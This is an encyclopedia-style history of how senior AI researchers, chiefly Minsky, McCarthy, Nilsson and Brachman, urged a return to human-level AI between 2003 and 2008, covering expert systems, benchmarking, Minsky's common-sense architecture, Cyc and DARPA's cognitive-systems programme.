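# Senior AI Researchers' Calls to Return to Human-Level AI, 2003–2008

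## How human-level intelligence stopped being AI's working goal, 1956–2001

Between about 2003 and 2008, several founders and senior figures of artificial intelligence (AI) argued that their field had stopped pursuing its original goal. Marvin Minsky, John McCarthy, Nils Nilsson and Ronald Brachman disagreed about methods, but all four thought that AI had settled for useful specialised programs and should aim again at human-level AI, a machine able to do roughly the full range of intellectual tasks that people can do. By contrast, a system built for one kind of task, such as playing chess, is narrow AI however well it performs. The term also covers research aimed at such systems.

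### The goal and the people who held it

Human-level intelligence was AI's goal when the field got its name. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) proposed that ten people spend two months at Dartmouth College in the summer of 1956 testing the conjecture that every feature of intelligence can be described precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. The group would try to make machines use language, form abstractions, solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves. The proposers mentioned no application for this work. They expected a significant advance on at least one of these abilities that summer. They granted that the computers of the day might be too slow and too small, but thought the main obstacle was that nobody knew how to write programs that made full use of them.

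Alan Turing had set a similar goal in 1950 and proposed a test for it. In the Turing test, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden machine and a hidden person, and the machine passes if the interrogator cannot reliably tell which is which. The test became the popular stand-in for human-level AI, though researchers never agreed on it. Pat Hayes and Ken Ford, for instance, opposed using it to measure the field's progress, as Nilsson (2010) recounts in *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence*.

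Minsky, McCarthy, Nilsson and Brachman were all established AI researchers. When Minsky signed the Dartmouth proposal, he was a junior fellow at Harvard and had built a machine to simulate learning in networks of nerve cells. He later co-founded MIT's AI laboratory and trained many of the people who went on to run the field. McCarthy, then an assistant professor of mathematics at Dartmouth, invented the programming language Lisp, founded Stanford's AI laboratory, and first proposed that programs should hold their knowledge as statements in logic. Nilsson joined the field a few years after them. At the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) he worked on Shakey, an early mobile robot that planned its own actions. He wrote a standard textbook in 1980, became a professor at Stanford, and served as president of AAAI, the main American scientific society for AI. Brachman, born in 1949, belongs to the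 next generation. His doctoral work at Harvard led to KL-ONE, a system for organising concepts and their properties that gave rise to a family of knowledge-representation languages. He later worked at Bell Labs, and in 2002 he took charge of the computing office at DARPA, the US defence department's agency for advanced research.

### Forecasts and funders

AI's founders publicly predicted quick results. Herbert Simon, who with Allen Newell had written one of the first reasoning programs, said in a 1957 talk that machines already thought, learned and created, and that in "a visible future" they would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. *Overly Optimistic AI Predictions*, a teaching collection, includes Simon's 1957 forecast that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years and his 1965 forecast that machines would do any work a man can do within twenty. It also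 includes Minsky's 1967 forecast that the problem of AI would be substantially solved within a generation. The chess forecast came true after forty years, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997.

Not everyone in the field was as optimistic as Simon and Minsky. In the early 1970s Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, surveyed sixty-three people on when they expected human-level machines. In *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions*, AI Impacts found their predictions apparently more pessimistic than six well-known early forecasts and not much more optimistic than those of researchers in later surveys. But people remembered the forecasts of famous researchers, and the whole field had to account for them.

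Public money for AI became harder to get on the old terms. In 1966 an American committee known as ALPAC reported that machine translation had failed, and in 1973 the Lighthill report led to deep cuts in British AI research. The change at DARPA mattered more, since the agency had supported AI for over ten years with more than $50 million and few conditions. J. C. R. Licklider, who ran its computing office, sympathised with basic research. But Nilsson, whose work DARPA funded, recalls that in March 1975 Licklider asked him for a chart of his project's milestones, so that Licklider could mark the accomplishments in red. A month later Licklider warned leading researchers that DARPA's new director, George Heilmeier, wanted university groups to work on problems of real military use. Among other things, Heilmeier wanted programs that could read Morse code through noise and pick out key words in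 a stream of speech.

Nilsson objects that nobody can chart basic research this way, because some of the problems appear only as the work proceeds. He met the same demand when he proposed general-purpose robots in the 1970s and 1980s. Sponsors would ask, "Just exactly what is your robot going to do?" and the answer that it was supposed to be general-purpose seldom satisfied them. Nilsson has a stake in the dispute, but his account explains how a sponsor who has nothing against general systems can still favor narrow ones, because they are easier to defend when each project must be justified by its use.

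Sources disagree about how badly these cuts hurt the field as a whole. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, dates a first "AI winter", a period of collapsed funding and interest, from the mid-1970s to 1980. The historian Thomas Haigh, in *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM, 2024), argues that this winter never happened and that the AI research community grew steadily through the 1970s. The disagreement matters less to the fate of the founders' goal than it seems to, because a community can grow while its sponsors steer it towards shorter and more specific projects.

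### Expert systems

Early AI programs relied on general methods of reasoning, but by the 1970s many researchers had concluded that reasoning achieves little without a great deal of knowledge. The quickest way to show the value of knowledge was to pick a small field and write down what its specialists knew. This led to expert systems, programs that reach conclusions by chaining together a few hundred or a few thousand if-then rules drawn from interviews with experts. MYCIN, built at Stanford, diagnosed blood infections. XCON, which worked out the configuration of each computer sold by the manufacturer DEC, began with 480 rules. DEC claimed that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. By 1985, companies were investing about $1 billion a year in expert systems, by the usual estimates.

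The expert-systems business failed because the systems were expensive to maintain and brittle. By 1989, according to Haigh, DEC employed 59 technical staff to maintain its expert systems, and few other companies could afford to replace experts with rules that needed experts of their own. A system could also go badly wrong when a case fell outside its rules, and it could not detect the problem. According to one story, McCarthy once entered a male patient who had undergone amniocentesis, a test done in pregnancy, into MYCIN, and the program accepted the case because nobody had thought to give it a rule that men do not get pregnant.

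MYCIN lacked commonsense knowledge, the everyday facts about objects, people and events that adults take for granted. People pick up this knowledge without effort and so rarely write it down, which made it far harder to collect than medical expertise. Most builders of expert systems did not try to supply it. The main exception was Doug Lenat, who in the 1980s began Cyc, a project to enter everyday knowledge by hand. He estimated that it would take about 2,000 person-years to enter enough for the system to learn the rest by reading. Cyc grew to millions of rules but never reached that point.

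The crash came at the end of the 1980s, and nobody disputes that this winter happened. DARPA's budget for basic AI and for Strategic Computing, its large military AI programme, fell from $47 million in 1987 to $31 million in 1989. AAAI lost members until the mid-1990s, and attendance at AI conferences dropped from a peak in 1986 to a low around 1999. Nilsson writes that during the winter researchers made fewer brave predictions, turned to what AI could achieve at the time, and grew content to add "bits of intelligence here and there" to databases, user interfaces and other ordinary software. Rodney Brooks, a robot builder at MIT, had put it more harshly in 1991, saying that "nobody talks about replicating the full gamut of human intelligence any more."

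### The turn to measured results

The specialised fields began to make progress in the 1990s that anyone could check, so the decade was not only a retreat. Before then, researchers in language processing had judged a program largely by watching it. Veterans interviewed for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023) remember "patient money" from DARPA, which came without required deliverables, and demonstrations on toy problems. One of them said the measure of success was "Oh my God it does that?" Such demonstrations did not show whether a program was better than the previous year's, or how it would do on sentences its author had not chosen.

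DARPA adopted the Common Task Framework as its remedy in the late 1980s. Every group works on the same task with the same training data, and a referee scores each program on test data that the competitors have not seen. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) traces the idea to an old charge by John Pierce, the Bell Labs engineer who had chaired ALPAC, that researchers let the glamour of theory mislead them about actual performance. With a fixed task and an automatic score, researchers could evaluate an experiment every hour instead of twice a year, and small improvements added up even when breakthroughs were rare. The Penn Treebank, a large body of English text with the grammar of each sentence marked by hand, appeared in 1993, and groups worked to raise their scores on it. Several of the interviewed veterans welcomed the change because comparing results on one dataset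 brought people together to exchange ideas, but others disagreed sharply.

The new method suited statistics because programs that learn from examples already need large datasets and improve in small steps that a score can measure. Judea Pearl's work on reasoning with probabilities, collected in a 1988 book, gave the rest of AI a statistical foundation too, and leading researchers from rival camps adopted it within a few years. The score also gave funders a chart on which to mark progress, which Licklider had asked Nilsson for in 1975. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), the framework replaced grand claims about general intelligence with concrete learning problems.

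Nobody had a comparable score for general intelligence. *AI Evaluation* (2014) distinguishes between evaluating a specialised system by its performance on its task and evaluating a general system by its abilities, and in practice AI researchers did the former. This practice fits the definition given by Minsky, later one of the critics, who had called AI the science of making machines do things that would require intelligence if people did them. By that definition, a machine that does one such thing by brute calculation is a success, whether or not it can do anything else.

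### Speech recognition as a narrow success

Speech recognition shows both what the turn achieved and where it stopped. In the 1970s DARPA funded speech understanding as a problem in AI, and researchers tried to build in knowledge of language and of the subject under discussion. None of the resulting systems could respond in real time or handle a large vocabulary, and Heilmeier refused to continue the programme. *Between the Booms* (Haigh, Communications of the ACM, 2024) describes the different approach taken by Fred Jelinek's group at IBM. The group estimated from a large collection of text how likely each word is to follow another, and used those probabilities to choose among the words a sound might represent, without trying to make the machine understand the speaker. They used 100 million words of legal documents that IBM had made machine-readable while defending itself in antitrust cases.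 By 1984 the system could reliably transcribe speech from a vocabulary of five thousand words, although a mainframe took all night to process a sentence. By the end of the 1990s ordinary people could dictate to a personal computer.

A person who can take dictation in English can also answer a question about the letter, notice that it contradicts yesterday's, or explain it to a colleague. The dictation program could do none of this. It used the probabilities of word sequences to choose between "flour" and "flower", without any information about baking or gardens. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) explains why such successes mislead. People become good at a particular task by using a broad ability to acquire skills, so a person's skill is evidence of that ability. Much of the intelligence behind a chess program or a speech recogniser came from the engineers who designed it, so the program's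 skill need not be evidence that it has the same broad ability.

IBM did apply the same statistical method to translation in the late 1980s, with equally striking results, but it had to collect new data and train a new system. A defender of the field's work in the 1990s could fairly say that this was how a science ought to advance, and that attempts to write down background knowledge by hand had achieved little by comparison. Hayes and Ford went further and rejected human-level AI as a goal, arguing that programs already outperformed people in many areas and that the world already had plenty of humans. The senior figures who wanted to restore the old goal therefore had to show not only that the field had changed course, but also that it lacked something that more specialised successes would not supply.

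### The insiders and the AGI movement

In the 2000s another group, easily confused with the first, took up much the same goal under the name artificial general intelligence (AGI). Ben Goertzel, its best-known organiser, chaired the Artificial General Intelligence Research Institute and was director of research at the Singularity Institute, a small organisation concerned with the potential benefits and dangers of machines more intelligent than people. The AGI researchers chose their term to set their work apart from mainstream AI, and they held their own workshop in 2006 and an annual conference from 2008.

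Minsky, McCarthy, Nilsson and Brachman belonged to the AI mainstream, or had done. They made their case largely through its institutions, such as AAAI's meetings and its *AI Magazine*, the established journals and, in Brachman's case, DARPA's budget. Their goal differed little from that of the AGI newcomers, and Nilsson remarks that Goertzel's institute used "AGI" in somewhat the same sense as he used "human-level AI". But they did not get the idea from the newcomers. Nilsson had protested in print against the drift to specialised tools in 1995, and McCarthy published a paper on the road to human-level AI in 1996, a decade before the first AGI workshop.

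## Minsky's charge that AI was "brain-dead" and his alternative, 2002–2006

Minsky's objection to the field's direction reached a much wider public than Nilsson's and McCarthy's, which had appeared in publications read mostly by other researchers. "AI has been brain-dead since the 1970s," he said in a talk at Boston University in 2003, and the technology magazine Wired reported it that May. The talk may have been part of *The Future of Human Nature*, a Pardee Center conference at the university, where Minsky sat on a panel about human genetic enhancement. According to Wired, he also called small robots the field's worst fad and complained that graduate students spent three years soldering and repairing them instead of making them smart.

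Techdirt's *Minsky Blasts Modern AI Research* (2003) attributed the dispute to academic politics and advised anyone unhappy with other people's work in the field to work on it themselves. Minsky had already done so in 2002, when he met nineteen other people in the Virgin Islands to plan a machine with common sense. He was also writing a book, *The Emotion Machine*, on how such a machine might think.

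### What Minsky said had gone wrong

Minsky thought that Wired had left out the important parts. On 14 May, rick++ (2003), in *"father" of A.I. bashes kids*, shared the article in a discussion group on Usenet, an early network of public message boards. A few hours later Minsky posted there "more or less what I told that reporter". The post is a better guide to his views than the slogan. In it he criticized the field's goals, its methods and the training of its students, and he had much better evidence for some of these complaints than for others.

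Minsky granted that early attempts to match human intelligence had led to many useful specialised programs. Programs that recognised spoken words, printed characters and faces were common, he said, and people took them for granted. But he objected that each new kind of problem needed an almost entirely new program, because no program had the commonsense knowledge to adapt to a problem its programmers had not foreseen. Thirty years of successes had therefore not produced anything more general.

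Even people who disagreed with Minsky about nearly everything else could accept that the field had largely dropped its old goal of human-level AI. In *Putting Minsky and Brooks Together*, Hearn (2003), speaking at MIT a few weeks before the Wired article, described Minsky and Rodney Brooks as the leading figures of opposed traditions. Minsky cared only about high-level thought, while Brooks wanted to build intelligence up from perception and movement, without a separate module for high-level thought. But Hearn said both wanted human-level AI, and that much of the work people called AI was not aimed at it.

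Minsky gave at least two explanations for why other researchers had given up on human-level AI, and they are in some tension. Asked by Discover magazine whether AI had gone bust in the 1980s, he said no, it had run out of "high-level thinkers". In the same interview he said that he could not get money to build anything really different, because government agencies wanted to know what a researcher would do in each month of the contract. He returned to funding in 2011, in Web of Stories' *What I think is wrong with modern research*, recalling that when he and McCarthy spent the summer of 1952 at Bell Labs, their hosts told them to choose problems that might take forty years. If sponsors were steering researchers towards short projects, as Nilsson's experience also suggests, that could explain the change without any loss of able people. Davies (2005), in *AI is not brain dead, but perhaps it's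 mentally handicapped*, added a reason from inside the universities. Anyone who builds a general system has to borrow parts from everybody else, and colleagues then ask what the builder contributed, so it is safer to improve a known search algorithm for one particular use.

Minsky complained that researchers each picked one method and expected it to do everything. Scientific American's *The Many Minds of Marvin Minsky (R.I.P.)* relates that he told an interviewer the field suffered from "physics envy", a wish to reduce the brain's intricacies to a few simple formulas. In a handout for a 2008 symposium, *2001 is Past, but where is Hal?*, Minsky (2008) listed the popular methods with the flaw he saw in each. Reinforcement learning, which trains a program by rewarding good outcomes, needed a better way to work out which of its many steps had earned the reward. Rule-based systems did not scale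 up. In a talk on his book, Minsky (2008) explained that beyond a few thousand rules, too many apply to the same case and nobody knows how to settle the conflicts. Statistical methods summarised past experience and were no help when something new happened. Formal logic was too rigid for analogies, which Minsky thought were central to how people reason. Neural networks, which learn by adjusting the strengths of many simple connections, stored what they learned as numbers that no higher-level process could inspect, so they could not reflect on their own work.

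Minsky considered reflection about as important as common sense. He argued that a program that cannot examine what it has just done cannot find out why it failed, and so can improve only in ways its designer arranged in advance. He used this argument against what he called baby machines, programs that start with almost no knowledge and are supposed to learn everything from experience. "You cannot teach algebra to a cat," he wrote, and a human infant, unlike a cat, is born with the machinery to think about why it succeeds or fails.

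Minsky said that none of these methods had reached a high level of thought by 2003. This was a matter of record, and few of their users would have denied it. He also predicted that none of them could do so alone, and his main evidence was that none had done so yet.

Minsky gave the least evidence for his complaint about students. He described robot-building as an epidemic that had infected almost every university, and said its victims mostly repeated techniques whose limits had been understood since the 1950s and 1960s, or struggled with loose connections and slack joints. He did not say how many students he meant or give evidence about what became of them. According to Big Think's *Is Artificial Intelligence a Failure?*, he was still complaining at an MIT symposium some years later about students who got excited over robots that played soccer or made funny faces but did not make them any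 smarter.

### When the good years were

Accounts differ slightly on when the field stopped advancing. Wired wrote "since the 1970s", while rick++ summarised the same article as a complaint about the past fifteen years, and Minsky's 2008 handout put the end of rapid progress at around 1980. The handout's date fits his explanation best, because he thought the trouble began when the field split into specialities, each with its own method.

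As an example of the earlier progress, Minsky (2008) praised a 1961 program by James Slagle, a student at MIT, that solved freshman calculus problems nearly as well as a good freshman. Another example was a program for algebra word problems, written three years later by another student, Daniel Bobrow. In one of these problems, Bill's father's uncle is twice as old as Bill's father, in two years Bill's father will be three times as old as Bill, and the three ages add up to 92. Bobrow's program could process just enough English to turn each sentence into an equation, and solving the three equations shows that Bill is eight, his father 28 and the uncle 56.

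That was remarkable for 1964. But with a total of 12 instead of 92, the same equations make Bill a newborn whose father is four. A child would see that this is absurd, but a program that can only turn sentences into equations has no way to reject it. By the standard that Minsky applied to the work of the 1990s, the programs of the 1960s were narrow too. Minsky partly admitted this when he told Discover that AI had gone through a kind of backwards evolution, in which programs did well at calculus and chess before any of them could answer questions about a story in a first-grade reader. The later field mainly lacked the early field's ambition to build general programs.

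### The replies

Several prominent researchers answered Minsky in the Wired article. Stuart Russell of Berkeley, co-author of the field's leading textbook, found his comments surprising and disappointing, and pointed to great progress in learning, vision, robotics and reasoning. Rodney Brooks built robots and directed at the time the laboratory that Minsky had co-founded. He acknowledged that Minsky might have been criticizing him, but said that work on robots was driving advances in computer vision and other kinds of machine intelligence.

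Martha Pollack, a professor at Michigan and executive editor of a leading AI journal, thought that AI researchers were victims of their own success. People could search the internet and book flights by telephone, but once a problem was solved, she said, "we come to view it as just another computer system". Mind Hacks' *Minsky slams modern AI* (2005) made the same point about chess, which counted as proof of intelligence only until computers began to win. This is a fair point and explains much of the public's disappointment with AI, but it does not answer Minsky, who gave the specialised programs credit for what they did. His complaint would have been wrong only if the chess program had made it easier to write the flight-booking program.

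On Usenet, Unmesh Kurup gave a better defence of Brooks's approach than Pollack's remark, reminding Minsky that evolution had produced limbs and movement before it produced brains like ours. Engineers need not follow the same order, but it has worked once, so somebody ought to keep trying it. Davies thought that Minsky looked only at high-level reasoning and ignored how much low-level sensing and movement matter. Davies also thought that the years of work behind a usable speech recogniser hardly deserved the word "brain-dead". Minsky answered such arguments by saying that the robot builders had hoped to move on from simple jobs to harder ones, but had never got far past the simple ones. In 2003 he was right about that. But nobody had reached a machine with a child's common sense from his own starting point, high-level reasoning with stores of everyday knowledge, either, so the lack of progress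 did not show which approach was better.

There are two general arguments for specialised research. First, other people can check the results of a narrow task, as they could with DARPA's scored tasks, whereas a plan for a whole mind has no such score, and its author can always say that the missing parts will fix its problems. Second, a general machine may need working parts before it is useful to join them. A household robot might have to hear a request, understand it, find the object, plan a path and grasp the object. If it gets each step right 80% of the time and the errors are independent, it will complete the whole task about 33% of the time. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, it will succeed about 95% of the time. On this view, the researchers who spent the 1990s improving speech recognisers were doing what an advocate of human-level AI should have wanted, even if that was not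 their aim.

The arithmetic favours specialists less than it seems to, however, because the parts' errors need not be independent. A speech recogniser that could draw on everyday knowledge would make fewer mistakes, so parts that are joined well can do better together than separately. A part built to win its own contest may also not suit the whole machine. For example, a program can score highly at recognising objects in photographs without producing any description that a planner could use. There is still a good case for doing specialised research first, but joining the parts may take further work even once they are good enough. If Davies was right about how colleagues judged such work, few people in universities had much reason to do it.

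### The St. Thomas symposium

Minsky's own attempt at the joining began before the Wired article. From 14 to 16 April 2002 he met Lenat, the psychologist and AI researcher Roger Schank, the novelist Vernor Vinge and others on the island of St. Thomas. The financier Jeffrey Epstein, later convicted of sex offences, paid for the meeting. Two years later Minsky published an account of it, *The St Thomas Common Sense Symposium*, with his doctoral student Push Singh and Aaron Sloman, a philosopher who had turned to AI and taught at Birmingham. The paper also included their own further thoughts.

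The participants agreed that no single technique, whether statistics, logic or neural networks, would cope with a wide enough range of problems. Minsky proposed choosing a technique by the number of causes at work in a problem and the size of each cause's effect. Statistical methods do well when there are many causes with small effects, as in judging from thousands of pixels whether a patch of a photograph shows skin or cloud. Logic suits problems such as checking whether a computer program is correct, where the answer can depend on a single bit. Much of everyday life, such as working out what other people are up to, seems to involve a moderate number of causes with moderate effects, and for these problems Minsky suggested reasoning from similar past cases. No method will work when there are many causes with large effects, so the best course then is to find another way to describe the problem.

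Minsky and colleagues call the scheme a first draft and concede that statistical methods had already succeeded at some tasks once usually handled by hand-written rules, such as working out the grammar of a sentence. If a method can succeed so far outside the range of problems the scheme assigns to it, the scheme cannot be used to predict that method's limits.

Singh proposed that the project begin with two simulated children playing with blocks. He argued that no existing system could handle even this scenario, because the children's concerns range widely. A child may wonder what will happen if he pulls out the bottom block, whether he can reach the green one, where he left the blue one, and whether to help with the other child's tower or knock it down. Each question belongs to what the participants called a mental realm, such as the physical, bodily or social, which has its own knowledge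 and ways of reasoning.

The proposal led to a heated debate. Some participants thought the blocks world was too limited, and Lenat suggested a simulated house like the one in the computer game *The Sims*. Others wanted to start with something useful, such as a search engine, and add common sense to it over time. Ben Kuipers of the University of Texas objected that most earlier projects had gone astray this way, because researchers found tricks that did the job well enough and stopped there, without having made any system more versatile. His objection is probably the best short argument against relying on specialised research, since it explains how each project can succeed without progress on the general problem. Most participants eventually accepted the simulated world.

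They also needed a way to measure their progress, since Minsky's critics could point to test scores. After the meeting Sloman devised a series of graded "miniscenarios". In the simplest, a person climbs a ladder, takes a box from a high shelf and climbs down. In a harder one, the ladder is too far to the side, and he must climb down and move it. Later he has to build the ladder from rungs and rails, and if the rungs fit loosely he should refuse to climb it and be able to explain why. Answering questions is as much a part of the test as climbing. If asked why he is going up the ladder, the person should say that he wants the box, not "to increase my height above the floor", which is true but not what a sensible person would say.

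Sloman meant his scenarios to be robust to variation, so that a program could not pass by following a prepared script. This improved on a single impressive demonstration. But nobody turned the scenarios into a shared, scored test, so researchers could not use them to tell which of two approaches was better.

### Layers and critics

At the symposium Minsky and Sloman each presented a design for a whole mind, and the designs were similar enough that their joint article treats them as one model. Both have several layers of processes, the lowest of which reacts to events automatically. The deliberative layer above it predicts, explains and plans. A reflective layer manages the deliberation, for instance by noticing which method of reasoning has been working. Minsky's version adds three more layers: a self-reflective layer with a model of the mind's own abilities, a self-conscious layer that compares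 those abilities with other people's, and a layer of ideals taken from the people one admires.

A set of critics moves such a mind from one method to another. Each critic is a process that recognises a particular kind of difficulty and then turns on a different "way to think", meaning a different selection of knowledge, goals and methods of reasoning. In his 2008 handout Minsky gave examples of rules that critics might follow: if a problem seems familiar, look for an analogy; if it is too hard, divide it into parts; if nothing else works, ask somebody for help. He counted emotions among the ways to think. On this account, anger changes how a person reasons by switching some mental resources on and others off, rather than by adding a feeling to his ordinary reasoning.

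Suppose that one of Singh's two children wants a green block on the far side of the table. Her reactive layer makes her reach for it at once, but her hand stops short. The deliberative layer simulates leaning over the table and predicts that her elbow would knock down the tower. Other ways of stretching turn out no better. The reflective layer examines these attempts rather than the blocks, and a critic in that layer detects that they all treated the problem as one about arms and distances. The critic activates social reasoning, which suggests that the other child could pass the block.

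He picks it up and keeps it for his own tower. Another critic detects that he is now a rival rather than a helper and switches her to a kind of economic thinking, so she offers him a block she does not need. The self-reflective layer may detect that she is getting bored and will not keep this up for long. In the self-conscious layer, she considers how she would look if she snatched the block, and her ideals, perhaps learned from a parent, count against doing so.

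The child in this story does not start again each time she changes her approach. Minsky wanted his machine to switch as smoothly, so he proposed that it keep several ways of thinking active at once. In *Part VI. Common Sense*, Minsky (2005), a draft chapter of *The Emotion Machine*, he suggested how different views of an event might stay connected. When Charles gives Joan a book, for example, the book moves from one hand to another, Joan gains the right to use it, and Charles may be hoping to win her favour. Minsky proposed that the mind links the corresponding parts of these interpretations, so that the giver in one is also the giver in the others. He called such a structure a "panalogy", for parallel analogy. If the physical interpretation of the gift doesn't explain what happens next, the mind can quickly switch to the social one.

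The participants at St. Thomas were broadly sympathetic, but some asked whether one reflective layer might be enough. Minsky replied that since existing theories explained so little of the mind, researchers should add parts to them and could simplify later. This reverses the usual scientific advice to keep theories simple, but it has some merit, because a theory can be too simple to describe its subject at all. However, a theory with enough parts can accommodate almost any behaviour, which makes it hard to say what observation would count against it.

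Ashwin Ram and Larry Birnbaum, two researchers at the meeting, made a more practical objection. They said that everyone might agree on the architecture and still not know what its components were. The article lists possible ways to think, such as making analogies to past experience and inferring another person's state of mind from one's own, but each of these was an open research problem in 2004 and had been for decades. The child must also understand the situation fairly well to see that her trouble is no longer a matter of reach, and a critic that can do this already has much of the common sense that the critics were supposed to help explain. Minsky answered that critics would draw on a large store of knowledge about when each way of thinking works and how it tends to fail. That moves the problem from reasoning to knowledge, which somebody still has to supply.

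Singh showed that the design could run on a computer. His doctoral program, EM-ONE, controlled two simulated robots that worked together to build a table. Its critics were arranged in six layers, with a further group of critics to decide which of the others to consult. The program used reactive, deliberative and reflective processes to work through a detailed scenario. This task was much simpler than what an ordinary four-year-old does in a day, however, and Singh died in 2006, before he could take the work much further. Minsky was still looking for people to build the full design when he spoke to Discover, and he thought five good programmers could do it in three to five years. Nobody ever tested a machine with his critics and layers against simpler ones on the same problems, and the theory he published in *The Emotion Machine* in 2006 remained a proposal.

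### Gathering everyday knowledge by hand

The machine Minsky had in mind would need an enormous number of ordinary facts. His draft chapter gives examples: a string can pull but not push, people go indoors when it rains, and nobody likes to be interrupted. Few of these facts are useful unless they are connected to a goal. Knowing that people go indoors when it rains helps only if one also knows that they do not want to get wet. Minsky told Discover that existing collections lacked this kind of reason and could fail to answer a question a three-year-old might ask, such as why someone who willingly steps into a shower would want to stay dry in the rain.

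Lenat had been building Cyc since 1984, and by the time of the symposium it contained more than a million facts and rules. He told the meeting that an adult's common sense might require 100 million. At the pace of the first eighteen years, his staff would have needed well over a thousand years to finish, and he was planning to enlist thousands of volunteers. His colleagues disagreed about how much he had already done. Jeffrey Siskind, who worked on vision and language, doubted that Cyc knew enough about space and perception to interpret a scene. Schank thought that its logical statements were the wrong form for analogies and that stories would work better. Oliver Steele, a software designer, concluded that the project's results would show whether Cyc was 90 per cent of the solution or only 10.

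Minsky was friendlier to Cyc than most. In 2003 he called Lenat the only major researcher to have worked intensively on the problem, although he thought Cyc still knew far less than a child of two or three. He also expected that each of Cyc's million entries would still need further notes on what problems it could help solve, when to use it and when not to, and how to adapt it.

In 1996, according to Prospect's *Artificial intelligence tragedies*, Singh had written a paper called "Why AI Failed", which asked researchers to give up piecemeal work and return to building whole intelligences, and which Bill Gates praised. He then started Open Mind Common Sense at MIT, a website where any volunteer could type in everyday facts in plain English. By 2004 some 14,000 people had contributed about 700,000 statements. This was much faster and cheaper than Cyc, but the two projects' totals are not directly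 comparable, because Cyc's staff wrote in a formal language that a program could reason with directly, while Open Mind's English sentences had to be converted first. Singh's colleagues converted them by extracting simple relations between concepts, such as what a thing is used for or where people usually find it. The result was a network called ConceptNet, which other programs used for many years.

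Neither project came near 100 million items, but the total was probably not the real obstacle. Kurup had asked Minsky on Usenet whether a person who lacked half of Cyc's facts would cease to be human. Such a person obviously would not, which suggests that common sense depends at least as much on how people learn and apply such facts as on the facts themselves. The St. Thomas participants had made a similar point when they called for knowledge about how to reason as well as knowledge about the world.

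### Machine common sense after Minsky

In 2011 Hector Levesque, a Canadian researcher in the logical tradition, proposed the next well-known test of common sense. Each question requires working out what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big," "it" is the trophy, but if "big" is changed to "small," "it" is the suitcase. Levesque called these pairs of sentences Winograd schemas, after Terry Winograd, whose 1970 program for discussing a world of blocks Minsky counted among the field's early triumphs. The idea was that grammar cannot settle such questions, so a machine would have to know something about trophies and suitcases.

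In a 2016 contest the best program answered 58 per cent of such pronoun questions correctly. Three years later language models, neural networks that learn to predict words from very large amounts of text, had reached about 90 per cent on the original set. Researchers then assembled WinoGrande, some 44,000 problems from which they had tried to remove accidental clues in the wording. People answer 94 per cent of these correctly, and in 2023 GPT-4 answered about 87 per cent. In 2022 some of the original challenge's developers conceded that machines had beaten it, but not that the machines had common sense, because success had turned out to require less than they had supposed.

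Later tests measured whether models notice when a fact they know is relevant. One question in SimpleBench, a set of everyday puzzles from 2024, has a cook drop ice cubes into a hot frying pan over several minutes and asks how many whole cubes remain. The answer is zero because the ice has melted, though the question includes numbers that suggest a calculation. When the test appeared, a small group of ordinary people averaged about 84 per cent and the best model about 42. In November 2025 Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 76. A model that misses the frying-pan question can nearly always explain, if asked, that ice melts in a hot pan. Such mistakes look much more like the failures of self-checking that Minsky complained of than the ignorance that Cyc was supposed to fix.

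In 2008 he wrote that no program could tell a dog from a cat, recognise the objects in a typical room, or answer questions that any four-year-old could. Ordinary AI systems now do all three. They can also answer most of Sloman's questions about the ladder, including why it is safer if somebody holds the bottom, but these answers do not show whether a machine can move and climb a real ladder.

Machines eventually acquired everyday knowledge by a method that Minsky had expected to fail. The baby machines he criticised at St. Thomas included chatbots that tried to learn language by generalising from thousands of conversations. Language models do much the same with vastly more text, and they learned everyday facts without anyone writing down that strings cannot push. Minsky and his co-authors had thought that neither baby machines nor Cyc would get far unless somebody first designed an architecture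 with many ways to reason and reflect. They were wrong about baby machines, though Minsky had objected only that nobody yet knew how to build one, not that the idea was unsound. The models that do best on hard problems now write out their reasoning, look for mistakes in it and try another approach when they get stuck. Minsky wanted machines to reason much like this, but he expected to design the ability, whereas the models learned it in training.

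## DARPA's learning assistants, 2002–2008

Minsky complained that no agency would pay him to build anything really different. DARPA's Information Processing Technology Office, the successor to the office from which Licklider had funded AI with few conditions, had the money for such work. Ronald Brachman took it over in 2002 and made "cognitive systems" its goal. Over the next six years, DARPA paid hundreds of researchers to build software assistants that would learn from their users, and funded yearly tests of how much the assistants had learned.

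### "Systems that know what they're doing"

DARPA (2002) announced the initiative in June with a call for proposals. It wanted computers that could reason with large amounts of knowledge, learn from experience, explain themselves, take advice in ordinary language and cope with surprises. DARPA called these "systems that know what they're doing", a phrase it linked to processing knowledge and reflecting on one's own behaviour. By that definition, a scheduling program could qualify if it detected that its search for a free room was failing and asked its user for help.

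Brachman based his case more on the state of ordinary software than on the nature of intelligence. In *DARPA's New Cognitive Systems Vision*, Brachman and his deputy, Lemnios (2002), observed that fast processors and cheap memory had led engineers to build systems too large for anyone to understand, secure or maintain. They argued that a computer that knew its own purpose could take over some of the upkeep, for example by diagnosing a failure and reconfiguring itself. Their answer to sponsors like Nilsson's, who distrusted general-purpose machines, was that the ability to cope with the unforeseen is useful in itself, since nobody can write a rule in advance for every failure.

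They also had to explain why DARPA should now succeed at something AI researchers had attempted before. They wrote that computer hardware would soon match the capacity of animal brains and perhaps human ones, that neuroscientists had learned a great deal in the 1990s, and that AI programs were already doing real work, from controlling space missions to recognising speech. They conceded that none of these was decisive alone. The working programs were the best evidence, but each did one kind of job, so their success did not show that anyone could combine them into something broader. The assistants that followed drew little on neuroscience, which DARPA pursued from 2005 in a separate programme on brain-inspired architectures.

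Brachman's sketch of a cognitive system closely resembled the design that Minsky and Sloman had presented at St. Thomas two months before DARPA's announcement. Both had reactive, deliberative and reflective processes. A driver stays in lane reactively, deliberates about which turn to take, and needs reflection to realise that he has passed the same petrol station three times. The sketch had no separate component for learning. In *DARPA's Impact on AI*, Brachman, Gunning and Burke (2020) explain that they expected learning to happen throughout the system, because people learn facts, skills and habits in different ways and use them all together.

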